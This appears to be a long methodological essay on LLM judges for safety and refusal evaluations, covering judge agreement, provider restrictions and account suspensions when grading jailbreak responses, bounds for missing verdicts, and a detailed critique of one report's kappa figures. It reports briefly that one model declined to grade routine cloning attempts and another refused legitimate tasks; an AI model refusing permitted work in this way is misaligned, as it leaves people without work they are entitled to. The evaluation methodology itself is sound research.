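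The two studies are compatible if agreement depends on how closely the models are related. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra belong to one generation from one developer, and probably share much of their training. GPT-5.5 and o3 come from the same developer too, but agreed far less often. "Same vendor" and "same family" are therefore crude labels, and some of the families in the security study may be no more closely related than GPT-5.5 and o3. The tasks also differ. A shared lineage can't raise agreement by much when judges choose between two verdicts and most already agree, but it could raise it far more when they choose one step out of dozens.

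Han and Kim found that three Claude judges agreed with each other more than three small judges from different providers did. The average weighted kappa on news summaries was 0.707 for the Claude judges and 0.578 for the small judges. On medical answers, it was 0.410 for the Claude judges and 0.378 for the small judges. Two of the Claude models were larger than any of the small judges, so size may explain part of the gap.

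Judges from different vendors can still make the same error. In a preliminary check by Han and Kim, one criterion counted as met only if the response did not ask the user for more information. The test response contained only such questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the response failed the criterion, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna, from a different vendor, also gave the response a passing score.

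## Why a closed judge may be unavailable for adversarial text

To add a closed judge to a panel, an evaluator has to send every response to the company that runs the model. Each grading request includes the harmful prompt, perhaps worded to get past a model's training, and sometimes a response that fulfils it. The company's safeguards against misuse are designed to detect much of this material, so they may block the grading request and leave the evaluator without a verdict, even though the evaluator only wants a label.

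### What providers forbid, and why

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking without Anthropic's prior authorisation. Jailbreaking means getting harmful output from a model despite its safeguards. (The latest version of the policy takes effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to it.) Grading doesn't obviously break this rule, because the user requests a label and not harmful output. But Anthropic may warn, slow down, suspend or ban users on suspicion of a violation.

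OpenAI's rules work in a similar way. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account?* says that prompts as well as outputs can lead to a warning, and another OpenAI help page lists repeated violations after warnings as grounds for closing an account. Sending adversarial prompts to a judge could therefore draw a warning even if the judge only ever answers "refused" or "complied". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) says that people who break or circumvent the company's safeguards may lose access. The 2026 version, effective 20 November, describes the rules as one part of a wider system of guardrails.

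The companies have good reasons for these restrictions. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it revokes access when it detects someone trying to use its tools to plan or carry out violence. The text of a request doesn't prove that its sender is an evaluator, and if providers exempted everything that looked like grading, people with other aims would have a reason to imitate it. But OpenAI also acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims, and it calls its approach conservative where the same knowledge can serve good and bad ends.

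### Suspended accounts

An account suspension stops the whole run, because every later request fails whatever it contains. Schwinn and colleagues left proprietary models out of *A Coin Flip for Safety* partly because "submitting harmful queries for judgment frequently triggers account suspensions". They don't name a provider or count the suspensions, so "frequently" is hard to interpret. Other teams have completed large labelling runs with closed models. Helm and colleagues paid for more than 400,000 labels from gpt-4o-mini, and Zhang and colleagues used gpt-5-mini to label about 40,000 responses.

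Schwinn and colleagues also warn that interrupted runs can bias the results. If an evaluator grades responses one model at a time, a suspension halfway through leaves some models fully graded and others not graded at all. Grading the responses in random order would at least spread the missing verdicts evenly across models.

Anthropic forbids people to get around a ban by using a second account, so the authorised route for a banned evaluator is to appeal. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* tells safety researchers to appeal if they think a warning or suspension was a mistake.

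### Blocked requests and judges that decline

Many providers run a filter, a separate program that can block a request before or while the model answers, and the evaluator may then see an error. DataRobot's *safety_refusal*, the documentation for an AI software company's refusal benchmark, notes that the filter on the company's gateway can reject adversarial prompts with error 400 (bad request). The benchmark treats this as a judge failure and marks the result as inconclusive. It scores safe responses 1 and unsafe ones 0, so a program that turned errors into zeros would record every blocked request as a harmful response.

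Other filters decline a request without returning an error. Several current Claude models have safety classifiers that do this. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the reply has the code for success (HTTP 200) but usually no text. A separate field marks the refusal and normally includes a category such as "cyber", "bio" or "general_harms". A program that checks only for errors will miss the refusal. The classifier can also stop an answer partway through, and Anthropic advises developers to discard the partial text.

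Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can trigger these classifiers. It charges for some declined requests to discourage large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, but only in categories where it measures few false positives. It does not charge in the "cyber" and "general_harms" categories, which suggests that the classifiers stop more harmless requests there. Much of the text in a refusal evaluation would fall into these two categories.

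Another category, "reasoning_extraction", affects grading prompts on any subject. It covers requests for the model to write out its reasoning, for example in a marked section before the answer. Evaluators often ask judges for something like this, hoping for more careful labels. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

Even without a filter, the judge may decline because it was trained to refuse such material. The evaluator then receives a sentence such as "I can't help with this" instead of a label. A program that extracts the label by searching the judge's answer for the word "refuse" may record the judge's own refusal as a refusal by the model under test.

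Evaluation software can also hide the problem. *Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation program Inspect, explains that Inspect treats a refusal as ordinary model output by default. If the model under test refuses, the sample typically scores zero, the same as a genuine failure at the task. Evaluators can set Inspect to raise an error instead, and this setting can also apply to the judge.

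### Fallback models

Anthropic offers an authorised way to recover some of these verdicts. If a classifier declines a request, the API can send the same request to another Claude model, and the reply names the model that answered. Evaluators can choose up to three fallback models or leave the choice to Anthropic. Rate limits and server errors don't trigger the fallback. UK AISI says the fallback isn't available for batches of requests or through other companies' cloud services.

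Fallback provides labels that would otherwise be missing, but it mixes two judges under one name. The second model, which may be less capable, labels the responses that triggered the first model's classifiers. Evaluators should therefore store the name of the model behind each label and calculate agreement separately for each model. Naming the fallback models is also safer, because Anthropic's recommendations can change between runs. When evaluators grade several responses in one conversation, requests made after a fallback can go straight to the second model for about an hour, including requests that the first would have accepted.

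### Judges that change or disappear

The other reason *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives for avoiding proprietary models is that providers often update or withdraw them without notice. When a provider withdraws a model, requests to it fail, so the evaluator can no longer fill gaps in an earlier run. Anthropic makes exceptions for certain retired models, and its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) links to a form for requesting access to them at the normal price.

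An update is harder to notice because labels keep arriving. The safeguards can also change even if the model doesn't. If an evaluator resends the missing requests months later, they may get through, but the new labels may in effect come from a different judge. Regrading a sample of already labeled responses would reveal a large change.

### A GPT-4o run that stopped after 100 responses

Rate limits cap how much a customer can send in a given time, whatever the text contains. Kadadekar (2026), in *Technical Report 148*, describes how they stopped one closed judge. The plan was for GPT-4o to label 13,724 stored responses, many of them to adversarial prompts. OpenAI's server began to answer with error 429, which means "too many requests". The program waited 21 seconds before each new attempt, up to five times per response, but this was too short for the limit to reset. Progress fell to about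 one response a minute, at which rate the full set would have taken nine and a half days. Kadadekar stopped the run after 73 minutes, with 100 responses processed and 94 usable labels. (The report gives two accounts of the timing. In one, the errors begin within minutes, and in the other only after about an hour.)

OpenAI's batch service offered a technical solution to this problem. It accepts a whole file of requests, returns the results within 24 hours and charges half the usual price. Kadadekar estimates that it would have finished the job in one to six hours for about $10. But the remaining work meant sending OpenAI about 6.5 million tokens of adversarial text, and Kadadekar decided not to do this without a research agreement because OpenAI might flag the organisation's account. Kadadekar reports that the stopped run did no harm, so the case is evidence that researchers hold back for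 fear of penalties, not that OpenAI imposed any.

The small number of GPT-4o labels distorted the first analysis. The program dropped every response that GPT-4o had not labelled, so it compared all the judges on about 100 responses, and a single judge appeared reliable enough. Kadadekar noticed the mistake because the agreement between two of the other judges was far from its value in an earlier analysis of the same responses. The corrected program compares each pair of judges on all the responses that both have labelled. With this correction, the conclusion was that every response needs several judges.

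### What access programmes offer

Kadadekar planned to apply to OpenAI's Researcher Access Program before trying again, but the programme doesn't remove the risk because the usage policies still apply in full. An approved application might help in an appeal by documenting the purpose of the work. The programme offers up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year, and the credits arrive four to six weeks after the decision.

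Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program also provides $1,000 in credits but no exemption. Anthropic takes action when an organisation's prompts reach "violation rate thresholds". If this rate is a share of all the organisation's prompts, evaluators are at a disadvantage, because nearly every prompt contains harmful text in an account used only for grading adversarial responses. In a large company's account, the same prompts would be a small share of the total.

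Anthropic names two alternatives for people who study jailbreaks or deliberately test safeguards. Those who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to start an internal approval process, and Anthropic marks the accounts it approves. Others can apply to its Model Safety Bug Bounty Program, which rewards research on jailbreaks. The first route is better for someone who needs thousands of labels, but few evaluators have such a close contact.

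Both companies also have programmes for vetted users in particular fields. Anthropic offers adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* is for people who defend computer systems, and its life science programme is for selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. OpenAI's usage policies still apply in both. Such access could help with grading responses about security or biology, but refusal evaluations usually also cover other subjects, such as fraud and harassment.

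In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues called on companies to protect good-faith safety research from account suspensions and legal action. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a 2025 policy brief based on that work, describes how researchers had to choose between waiting for unresponsive access programmes and risking their accounts. The 2024 study examined companies at the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the programmes for security and biology meet part of the demand. The general credit programmes still don't include the protection that Longpre and colleagues wanted. Without special approval, the simplest option is a local judge, and Kadadekar used only local judges for the main comparison.

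### Bounds for missing verdicts

Suppose an evaluation has N responses and the judge returns no verdict for m of them. Of the rest, it labels k "complied". If it had labelled all the missing responses "refused", the compliance rate would be k/N, and if it had labelled them all "complied", the rate would be (k + m)/N. The rate that the judge would have reported with no verdicts missing therefore satisfies

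k/N ≤ compliance rate ≤ (k + m)/N.

The bounds differ by m/N, the share of missing verdicts. They hold regardless of why verdicts are missing, but they don't account for errors in the judge's labels or random variation in which requests were chosen.

Recording missing verdicts as "refused" gives the lower bound, and recording them as "complied" gives the upper bound. Leaving them out gives k/(N − m), which lies between the two. This is right only if the missing responses comply as often as the others. That may be roughly true when a rate limit interrupts a run in random order, but whether a filter blocks a response or a judge declines to score it depends on the text.

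For example, suppose a model complies with 300 of 1,000 harmful requests, and every verdict the judge returns is correct. Because compliant responses contain more harmful text, the judge returns no verdict for 30% of them, but for only 2% of the refusals. It labels 210 responses "complied" and 686 "refused", and 104 verdicts are missing. Excluding the missing verdicts gives a compliance rate of 23.4%, while the true rate is 30%. The bounds, 21.0% and 31.4%, include the true rate.

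Missing verdicts can also make the compliance rate too high. If a filter reacts mainly to the request, it will block the most dangerous requests most often, and the model under test probably refused many of those. Most of the missing responses would then be refusals. A local judge that has labelled every response can indicate the direction of the bias. If its compliance rate is higher on the responses without a closed verdict than on the rest, the closed judge's compliance rate is probably too low.

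Missing verdicts make the difference between two models' compliance rates more uncertain than either rate alone. If 5% of verdicts are missing for each model, each rate has a range of 5 points, but the difference between them has a range of 10, or about 5 points in either direction. A defence that appears to lower compliance by 4 points might then have no effect if the same judge had returned every verdict.

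### A second judge that declined 63 times

*BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to apply these bounds to a real case. The benchmark tests whether AI systems can plan molecular cloning, in which scientists assemble and copy pieces of DNA. The tasks involve routine laboratory work, not adversarial text, and the outcomes are "pass" and "fail" instead of "complied" and "refused". GPT-6 Astra was the main model judge. As a check, Claude Mythos 5.1 regraded the attempts of six systems without access to the first results. Each system had made five attempts at each of 15 design tasks, for a total of 450 attempts.

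Mythos declined to grade 63 of them "under its own safety policy". These refusals probably came from the model itself, not a filter. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* states that Mythos 5 lacks Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers, and Mythos 5.1 isn't on Anthropic's list of models that have them.

Mythos agreed with the published outcome on 347 of the other 387 attempts (89.7%). As with compliance, the missing attempts put a lower and an upper bound on agreement over the full set. Agreement would be 77.1% (347/450) if Mythos disagreed on all 63 missing attempts, and 91.1% (410/450) if it agreed on all of them. The table applies the same calculation to parts of the data.

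| Attempts | Total | Declined | Agreement where graded | Bounds for all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 450 | 63 | 89.7% | 77.1% to 91.1% |
| Tasks with experimental records | 180 | 43 | 99.3% | 75.6% to 99.4% |
| Other tasks | 270 | 20 | 84.4% | 78.1% to 85.6% |
| By Claude Opus 5.5 | 75 | 1 | 85.1% | 84.0% to 85.3% |
| By the other five systems | 375 | 62 | 90.7% | 75.7% to 92.3% |

The declines don't look random. Six tasks came with experimental records, such as sequencing data or laboratory images. If Mythos had declined at random, about 25 of the 63 declines would have fallen on these tasks, but 43 did. Each system would also have had about ten declines, but Opus 5.5 had one and the others had 12 or 13 each. All six systems worked on the same tasks, so the task descriptions can't explain this difference. It must come from what the systems submitted or from some difference in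 how the second grading ran. Opus and Mythos are both Anthropic models, which may contribute to the difference, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

Agreement is 99.3% on the six tasks with experimental records, but nearly a quarter of the verdicts there are missing, so the bounds are also the widest. For five of those tasks, a program that checks DNA sequences decided the published outcome without any model judge, so the 99.3% mostly measures agreement between Mythos and that program. On the other nine tasks, the outcome also depended on GPT-6 Astra's score, and agreement was 84.4%.

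Declines that aren't random can still have little effect on the agreement rate. If the judges had agreed on the missing attempts in each group of tasks as often as on the graded ones, overall agreement would have been 90.3%, close to the 89.7% that Sivakumar and colleagues published. Their figure may therefore be representative, but that depends on an assumption about the 63 missing attempts that can't be tested with the 387 graded ones.

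Refusals also affected one of the systems under test. On a separate set of tasks, Gemini 4 Argon refused 104 of 500 attempts, and the benchmark counted these as failures. Its pass rate was 15.2%, or 19.2% with the refused attempts excluded. The lower rate is what a scientist using the system can expect, while the higher one better reflects how well it plans when it answers.

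## A worked case: one set of responses, six judges

Kadadekar's *Technical Report 148*, from May 2026, uses every kind of judge. It applies keyword rules, general models and safety classifiers to the same 13,724 responses, and a closed model to a small part of that set. Kadadekar is the sole author and published the report on a personal website without peer review. Kadadekar's *Edge LLM Inference Under Real-World Constraints* calls the wider project independent research. The report includes enough intermediate figures for readers to check the results, and several of them are inconsistent.

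### The responses and the judges

The responses come from *Technical Report 145*, which tested whether models become less safe when they store their working memory at lower numerical precision. Three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters generated the responses at temperature 0.

| Requests | Responses | What the judge has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, harmful requests | 3,000 | Did the model refuse? |
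| JailbreakBench, harmful requests | 1,700 | Did the model refuse? |
| Harmful requests in known jailbreak templates | 2,960 | Did the model refuse? |
| BBQ, questions that invite stereotypes | 4,364 | Is the answer biased? |
| TruthfulQA, questions about common misconceptions | 1,700 | Is the answer true? |

Only 7,660 of the responses, or 56%, concern refusal. Kadadekar converts all the judges' answers to "safe" or "unsafe", so "unsafe" can mean that the model complied with a harmful request, gave a biased answer or stated something false. A kappa for the whole set therefore combines agreement on three different questions.

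The general models are Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and the classifiers are ShieldGemma (9 billion) and Llama Guard 3 (8 billion). GPT-4o's interrupted run produced the 94 usable labels. The model judges all received the same grading prompt, with one version for each question, and could write at most 16 tokens. Gemma's labels came from the earlier study. The other three local models labelled the full set in under three hours on a laptop. Kadadekar reports that the whole project cost about 35 cents.

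The next table shows how many responses each judge flagged as unsafe. The counts for the full set come from comparing each judge with the majority vote, so they exclude the 130 responses where the vote was tied. All 94 responses in the last column are from AdvBench.

| Judge | Labels counted | Flagged "unsafe" | Share | Flagged among the 94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 13,594 | 4,386 | 32% | 29 |
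| Gemma 3 | 13,548 | 3,914 | 29% | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 | 12,809 | 2,517 | 20% | 0 |
| ShieldGemma | 11,982 | 2,138 | 18% | 37 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 11,982 | 7,453 | 62% | 91 |
| GPT-4o | | | | 21 |

On the 94 harmful requests, an evaluator could report a compliance rate of 0%, 22%, 31%, 39% or 97%, depending on the judge. All six judges agreed on only one of these responses, but they could have agreed on three at most, because Llama flagged none and Llama Guard flagged all but three.

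(The report gives lower shares for the classifiers, 15.6% for ShieldGemma and 54.6% for Llama Guard. Those figures divide by all 13,724 responses, although neither classifier has a usable label for the 1,700 truthfulness questions.)

Gemma agrees with the majority vote on 88% of responses, the keyword judge on 84%, Llama on 80%, ShieldGemma on 74% and Llama Guard on 49%. Kadadekar warns that these figures are inflated because each judge's own vote helps decide the majority. The report has no human labels, so it can't show which judges are right.

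### The decision rule

Kadadekar uses kappa to decide how many judges an evaluation needs. If kappa is 0.70 or more, one judge is enough. From 0.40 to 0.70, several judges must label every response and the majority decides. Below 0.40, the labels are unusable until someone redesigns the categories. The rule uses the kappa between the two model judges with the most responses in common and ignores the keyword judge.

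The two judges here are Gemma and Llama, which labelled the same 12,809 responses. They agreed on 84.8% of them. The published kappa was 0.6917, just below the 0.70 threshold for using a single judge. Kadadekar concludes that later studies in the project need several judges, which would cost three to four times as much per response.

The other kappas vary widely. The keyword judge's kappa was 0.36 with Gemma and 0.08 with Llama. Gemma and GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.88, but only on the 94 responses. Kappa ranged from −0.26 to −0.13 between the general models and the classifiers, and was 0.21 between the two classifiers.

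The thresholds come from an earlier report in the series, in which Gemma and a Claude model had a kappa of 0.925. Kadadekar doesn't link them to any error rate. The hypotheses about them also overlap. The main one is that kappa will be between 0.61 and 0.80, and the alternative is that it will be at least 0.70, so a result of 0.75 would have confirmed both. Kadadekar calls the hypotheses pre-registered but says in the limitations section that they were final only after the earlier results on the same responses were known.

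### Checking kappa against the label counts

The agreement rate and the counts above are enough to check the published kappa. Gemma flagged 28.9% of responses and Llama 19.7%, so chance agreement is 0.289 × 0.197 + 0.711 × 0.803 = 0.628, and

kappa = (0.848 − 0.628) / (1 − 0.628) = 0.59.

The report gives a chance agreement of 0.508 instead. With two labels, chance agreement is that close to one half only if at least one judge flags between 44% and 56% of responses. Neither Gemma nor Llama is near that range, according to the counts.

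The two sets of figures cover slightly different responses, but this can't explain the gap. Llama's share is almost the same in both, since at most 8 of its 12,817 usable labels are missing from either set. Gemma's share is less certain because Gemma also labelled 867 responses that Llama did not, and up to 128 of its labels are missing from the counts. Gemma could have flagged anywhere from 23.8% to 31.6% of the shared responses, which puts kappa between 0.55 and 0.61.

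If the agreement rate is right, the rule still requires several judges, and by a wider margin. Kadadekar notes that a threshold of 0.65 would have allowed a single judge, which is true of 0.69 but not of 0.61. Later reports in the series, including *Technical Report 167* (2026) and *Conclusive Synthesis, Phase 6*, repeat the 0.6917 figure without correction.

The next table shows the same check for the other large pairs, using the published agreement rates and chance agreement calculated from the label counts. Each range reflects uncertainty about which flagged responses belong to the pair.

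| Judges | Agreement rate | Published kappa | Kappa from label counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 84.8% | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.61 |
| Keyword and Gemma | 73.4% | 0.36 | 0.37 to 0.38 |
| Keyword and Llama | 58.8% | 0.08 | −0.14 to 0.00 |
| Gemma and ShieldGemma | 67.9% | −0.13 | −0.08 to 0.19 |
| Gemma and Llama Guard | 45.4% | −0.15 | −0.01 to 0.05 |
| Llama and Llama Guard | 42.1% | −0.26 | −0.04 to 0.08 |
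| Llama and ShieldGemma | 59.0% | −0.19 | barely possible |
| ShieldGemma and Llama Guard | 59.7% | 0.21 | impossible |

Only the kappa between the keyword judge and Gemma roughly matches the counts. In the last row, the agreement rate itself must be wrong. Llama Guard flagged 5,315 more responses than ShieldGemma, so the two must disagree on at least that many, but an agreement rate of 59.7% allows only about 4,840 disagreements. The agreement rate for Llama and ShieldGemma could be right only if the two judges almost never flagged the same response and Llama flagged none of the truthfulness answers.

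Some of the agreement rates are wrong, so the recalculated kappas may be wrong too. They show that the published figures contradict each other, but calculating the correct values would require the individual labels.

Even the kappa that matches the counts, 0.36 for the keyword judge and Gemma, is lower than the 0.43 reported earlier in *Technical Report 145*. Kadadekar attributes the difference to "expected sampling drift", but both figures cover 13,676 responses from the same set, and Gemma's labels were reused. No new sample was drawn, so the difference must come from how the labels were processed.

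The published interval for Gemma and Llama, 0.682 to 0.701, would be too narrow even if the kappa were right. It treats all 12,809 responses as independent, but the earlier study sent the same requests to the same three models under different technical settings. At temperature 0, many of the responses are probably near-copies of each other.

The missing verdicts add further uncertainty. Llama returned no usable label for 907 responses, 731 of them answers to the bias questions, so its agreement with Gemma across all 13,724 responses could be anywhere from 79.1% to 85.8%.

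### How much of the agreement concerns refusal?

A kappa for the refusal responses alone would be more useful than one for the whole set, but Kadadekar did not calculate it for Gemma and Llama. The program that produces kappas for each task still used GPT-4o's 94 labels. The report instead gives estimates "from full-corpus marginals", which range from 0.58 for the bias questions to 0.73 for AdvBench. These figures are guesses, because overall totals don't show how agreement is distributed across tasks.

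Llama's labels suggest that agreement on refusal was lower. Llama used "full refusal" 6,945 times, "partial refusal" 738 times and "compliance" only 12 times. Even if all partial refusals count as unsafe, at most 750 of its 2,517 flags concern refusal. At least 70% of the flags therefore come from the bias and truthfulness questions, so the kappa with Gemma depends heavily on those questions.

The 94 AdvBench responses provide the only measured comparison of Gemma and Llama on refusal. The two agreed on 73 of them (78%), but Llama gave every response the same label, so kappa is 0. The report's estimate of kappa for AdvBench is 0.73. Ninety-four responses are too few for a precise replacement, but they don't support a value that high.

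Gemma and GPT-4o agreed much more closely. Each flagged 21 of the 94 responses, and they agreed on 19 of them. *Technical Report 142* also found close agreement between Gemma and Claude Sonnet 4, with a kappa of 0.873 on 11,470 responses. Its agreement rate was 89.9%, which implies a chance agreement of only about 0.20, so that kappa probably covers more than two labels and isn't directly comparable. Gemma agrees well with two closed models from different vendors, so unless all three share errors, its low agreement with Llama is probably due more to Llama than to Gemma.

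The keyword judge flagged as unsafe all 21 responses that GPT-4o flagged, and 8 more. This would be expected if the extra 8 were refusals in unusual wording. The keyword judge passed the other 65 of the 94 responses, which contradicts Kadadekar's explanation that it reacts to harmful words in the request and so labels every AdvBench item unsafe. Kadadekar's report also describes the judge as searching the response. Agreement between keyword rules and model judges varies widely, with a kappa of 0.78 for the keyword judge and GPT-4o here but only 0.013 for keyword rules and a model judge on AdvBench in *Conclusive Report 134-137*.

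GPT-4o labelled 6 responses "compliance" and 12 "partial refusal", so most of its 21 flags must come from partial refusals, but the two labels add up to only 18. The report also gives conflicting accounts of how the responses were selected. In one, they were the first AdvBench items in the queue, and in the other they came from a pool chosen because judges had disagreed. If the second account is right, none of the kappas on these responses are representative.

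### The negative kappas

Kadadekar presents the negative kappas between general models and safety classifiers as the report's main discovery. In Kadadekar's explanation, the general models judge whether the response is a refusal, while the classifiers judge whether the whole exchange, including the request, contains harmful content. When a model refuses to explain how to build a bomb, a general model therefore returns "safe" and a classifier returns "unsafe", and each label is correct by that judge's criterion.

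The distinction is useful because a classifier that reacts to the request is a poor refusal judge, and Llama Guard's 91 flags out of 94 look like such a reaction. But the distinction alone doesn't explain a negative kappa. Kadadekar calls the two questions "orthogonal", meaning unrelated, and judges that answer unrelated questions should have a kappa near 0. Kappa is clearly negative only when one judge tends to flag the responses that the other passes.

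Mixing the tasks could produce this pattern. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of responses to harmful requests, regardless of their content, and 5% of answers to the bias questions, while a general model flags 10% of the first group and 30% of the second. Suppose also that the two judges' labels are unrelated within each group.

| Responses | Number | Classifier flags | General model flags | Agreement rate | Kappa |
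|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 7,660 | 95% | 10% | 14% | 0 |
| Bias questions | 4,364 | 5% | 30% | 68% | 0 |
| Both | 12,024 | 62% | 17% | 34% | −0.14 |

The pooled kappa is negative because the classifier flags mostly harmful requests and the general model flags mostly biased answers. The percentages are invented, but they fit what is known about Llama Guard and Llama. Llama Guard's total flags are close to the number of harmful requests, and Llama flagged at most about 10% of the responses to those requests.

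If this explanation is right, kappa should be near 0 within a single task. On the 94 AdvBench responses, both Gemma and GPT-4o had a kappa of −0.06 with ShieldGemma and −0.01 with Llama Guard. These values fit the mixing explanation, but the sample is small. For ShieldGemma, the simple formula for the standard error gives an interval of about −0.29 to 0.17, which also includes the published values.

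Mixing harmful requests with bias questions could also explain the agreement between the classifiers, because it can raise kappa if both flag more of the harmful requests. Kadadekar takes their kappa of 0.21 as evidence that they measure the same thing, but that figure also depends on the impossible agreement rate.

How Kadadekar ran the classifiers is another possible cause. Kadadekar gave ShieldGemma and Llama Guard the general grading prompt, which asked for labels such as "full refusal", instead of their own prompts. They often answered in their usual style instead, ShieldGemma with "Yes" or "No" and Llama Guard with "safe" or "unsafe". The program recorded each "Yes" as "unsafe". In ShieldGemma's own format, "Yes" means that the text breaks a policy, but the grading prompt contained no question about policy violations. If some of ShieldGemma's "Yes" answers meant "Yes, this is a refusal",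 the program reversed those labels.

The report describes ShieldGemma's behaviour inconsistently. In a first test on five AdvBench responses, ShieldGemma answered "Yes" to refusals, but in the example that illustrates the two questions, it answers "No" to a refusal and agrees with Gemma. Kadadekar accepts that using the classifiers' own prompt format would change the kappas but maintains that the explanation would hold either way. That confidence is premature, because the negative kappas might disappear with those prompts. Llama Guard 3 agreed closely with people about compliance in Bosco and Srinivasan's study.

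A calculation error may also explain part of the negative values. Gemma's comparisons with the two classifiers cover the same 12,018 responses, so the share that Gemma flagged must be the same in both. But the published chance agreement implies that Gemma flagged about 16% of the responses in the comparison with ShieldGemma and about 60% in the comparison with Llama Guard. At least one of the chance-agreement figures is therefore wrong, and so is the kappa calculated from it. If chance agreement is calculated from the label counts instead, both general models have kappas close to 0 with Llama Guard.

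Someone with access to the stored labels could check whether mixing tasks or a calculation error produced the negative kappas by recalculating kappa separately for the refusal and bias responses. This takes about three minutes, according to Kadadekar's timings. Testing the effect of the prompt format would require running each classifier again, which would take less than an hour per classifier on the same laptop.

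## How the choice of judges bounds a verdict

A safety verdict usually compares a compliance rate with a fixed limit or with another model's rate. In the earlier example, two judges both label 200 of 1,000 responses "complied" and 700 "refused", and disagree on the other 100, 50 in each direction. Suppose a developer will release the model only if it complies with at most 25% of harmful requests. If a response counts as compliant only when both judges label it "complied", the rate is 20% and the model passes. If one "complied" label is enough, the same labels give a rate of 30% and the model fails.

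### Voting rules

A voting rule sets how many judges must return "complied" before a response counts as compliant. Raising that number can lower the measured compliance rate but cannot raise it. Suppose a model complies with 10% of requests, each of three judges mislabels 10% of the model's refusals and 10% of its compliant responses, and the judges' errors are independent.

| "Complied" labels needed | False positive rate | False negative rate | Compliance rate |
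|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 0.1% | 34.4% |
| Two of three (majority) | 2.8% | 2.8% | 12.2% |
| Three of three (unanimity) | 0.1% | 27.1% | 7.4% |

A single judge of this kind would report 18%, so the majority vote comes much closer to the truth, but only because the errors are independent. If all three judges mislabelled the same responses, every rule would give 18%.

The best rule for combining judges' labels depends on which error is worse. Before a release, missing a compliant response is usually worse than a false alarm, which favours counting a response as compliant if any judge labels it "complied". A claim to have broken a model's safeguards should require more judges to agree. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows the effect of requiring a second vote, using about 12 million responses to 400 prompts. HarmBench's classifier alone found at least one success for all but 2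 prompts. When a second judge also had to label the response a success, 23 prompts had none.

With two judges, every disagreement is a tie. In the first example, counting the 100 ties as "refused" gives a success rate of 20%, and counting them as "complied" gives 30%. Leaving them out gives 200 out of 900, or 22.2%, and counting each as half a success gives 25%.

A third judge can break ties, but its labels matter only for the 100 responses on which the first two disagree, so the majority rate must lie between 20% and 30%. A third judge that always returns "refused" gives 20%, the same rate as counting only the responses that both of the first two flag. Llama 3.1 flagged none of the 94 AdvBench responses in Kadadekar's comparison, so a majority vote between it and any two other judges there would have flagged a response only if both of the others did.

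A panel with an odd number of judges can still tie. Three judges that choose between "refused", "partial" and "complied" can each return a different label. A panel of three also shrinks to two whenever one judge returns no verdict, unless the evaluators assign a default label, which then works like a vote.

### Checking a panel one judge at a time

Measuring a judge by its agreement with the panel's majority inflates its score, as Kadadekar warned, because the judge's own vote counts towards that majority. Suppose three judges each label responses by tossing a coin. A judge departs from the majority only when both of the others land on the opposite label, which happens a quarter of the time. Each judge therefore agrees with the majority on 75% of responses, with a kappa of 0.5. With five such judges, agreement is still 69%. Comparing each of the three judges only with the other two, on responses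 where those two agree, gives the correct figure of 50%.

Leaving out one judge at a time also shows whether the verdict depends on a single judge. Suppose a third judge labels 30 of the 100 disputed responses "complied". The majority rate is then 23%, and the model meets the 25% limit. Without the third judge, the rate ranges from 20% to 30% depending on how ties count, so the pass depends on the third judge's labels for a tenth of the responses.

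A panel doesn't necessarily label better than its best member. In the psychosis study, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, the three models answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 responses. Their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus and Gemini alone had 0.75, a difference far too small to matter with 448 judgments. The two human raters had a kappa of 0.80 with each other before they settled their disagreements.

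The majority vote would probably have done better if the judges' errors had been independent. If the labels were evenly split, the kappas of Gemini (0.75), Qwen (0.68) and Kimi (0.56) would correspond to error rates of 12.5%, 16% and 22%. With independent errors, a majority vote would then be wrong about 7% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.85. This is a rough estimate because the labels were probably not evenly split, but it suggests that the models often made the same mistakes. The panel's kappa was still higher than its members' average of 0.66, which helps an evaluator who doesn't have the human labels needed to identify the best judge.

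The overall kappa also hides large differences between the questions. The majority vote reached a kappa of 0.97 on whether a response failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's delusion.

### Rates, differences and rankings

Changing the judge affects absolute rates most. In *Escaping Alignment*, stricter labels reduced the share of responses counted as successful from 4.4% to 0.3% or less, although the responses were identical. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that judges' labels for individual responses were only moderately correlated, even when the judges were of the same type. It therefore reports results under several judges and warns against treating any one judge's rate as the truth.

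Differences between two models or conditions hold up better. If a judge has a false positive rate f and a false negative rate m, it will report

reported rate = f + (1 − f − m) × true rate.

When a judge has the same false-positive rate f and miss rate m on two models, the difference it reports between them is (1 − f − m) times the true one. For example, a judge with f = 5% and m = 10% reports a true difference of 5 points as 4.25. Any judge that does better than chance still puts the models in the right order, however many there are, as long as its error rates are the same for all of them.

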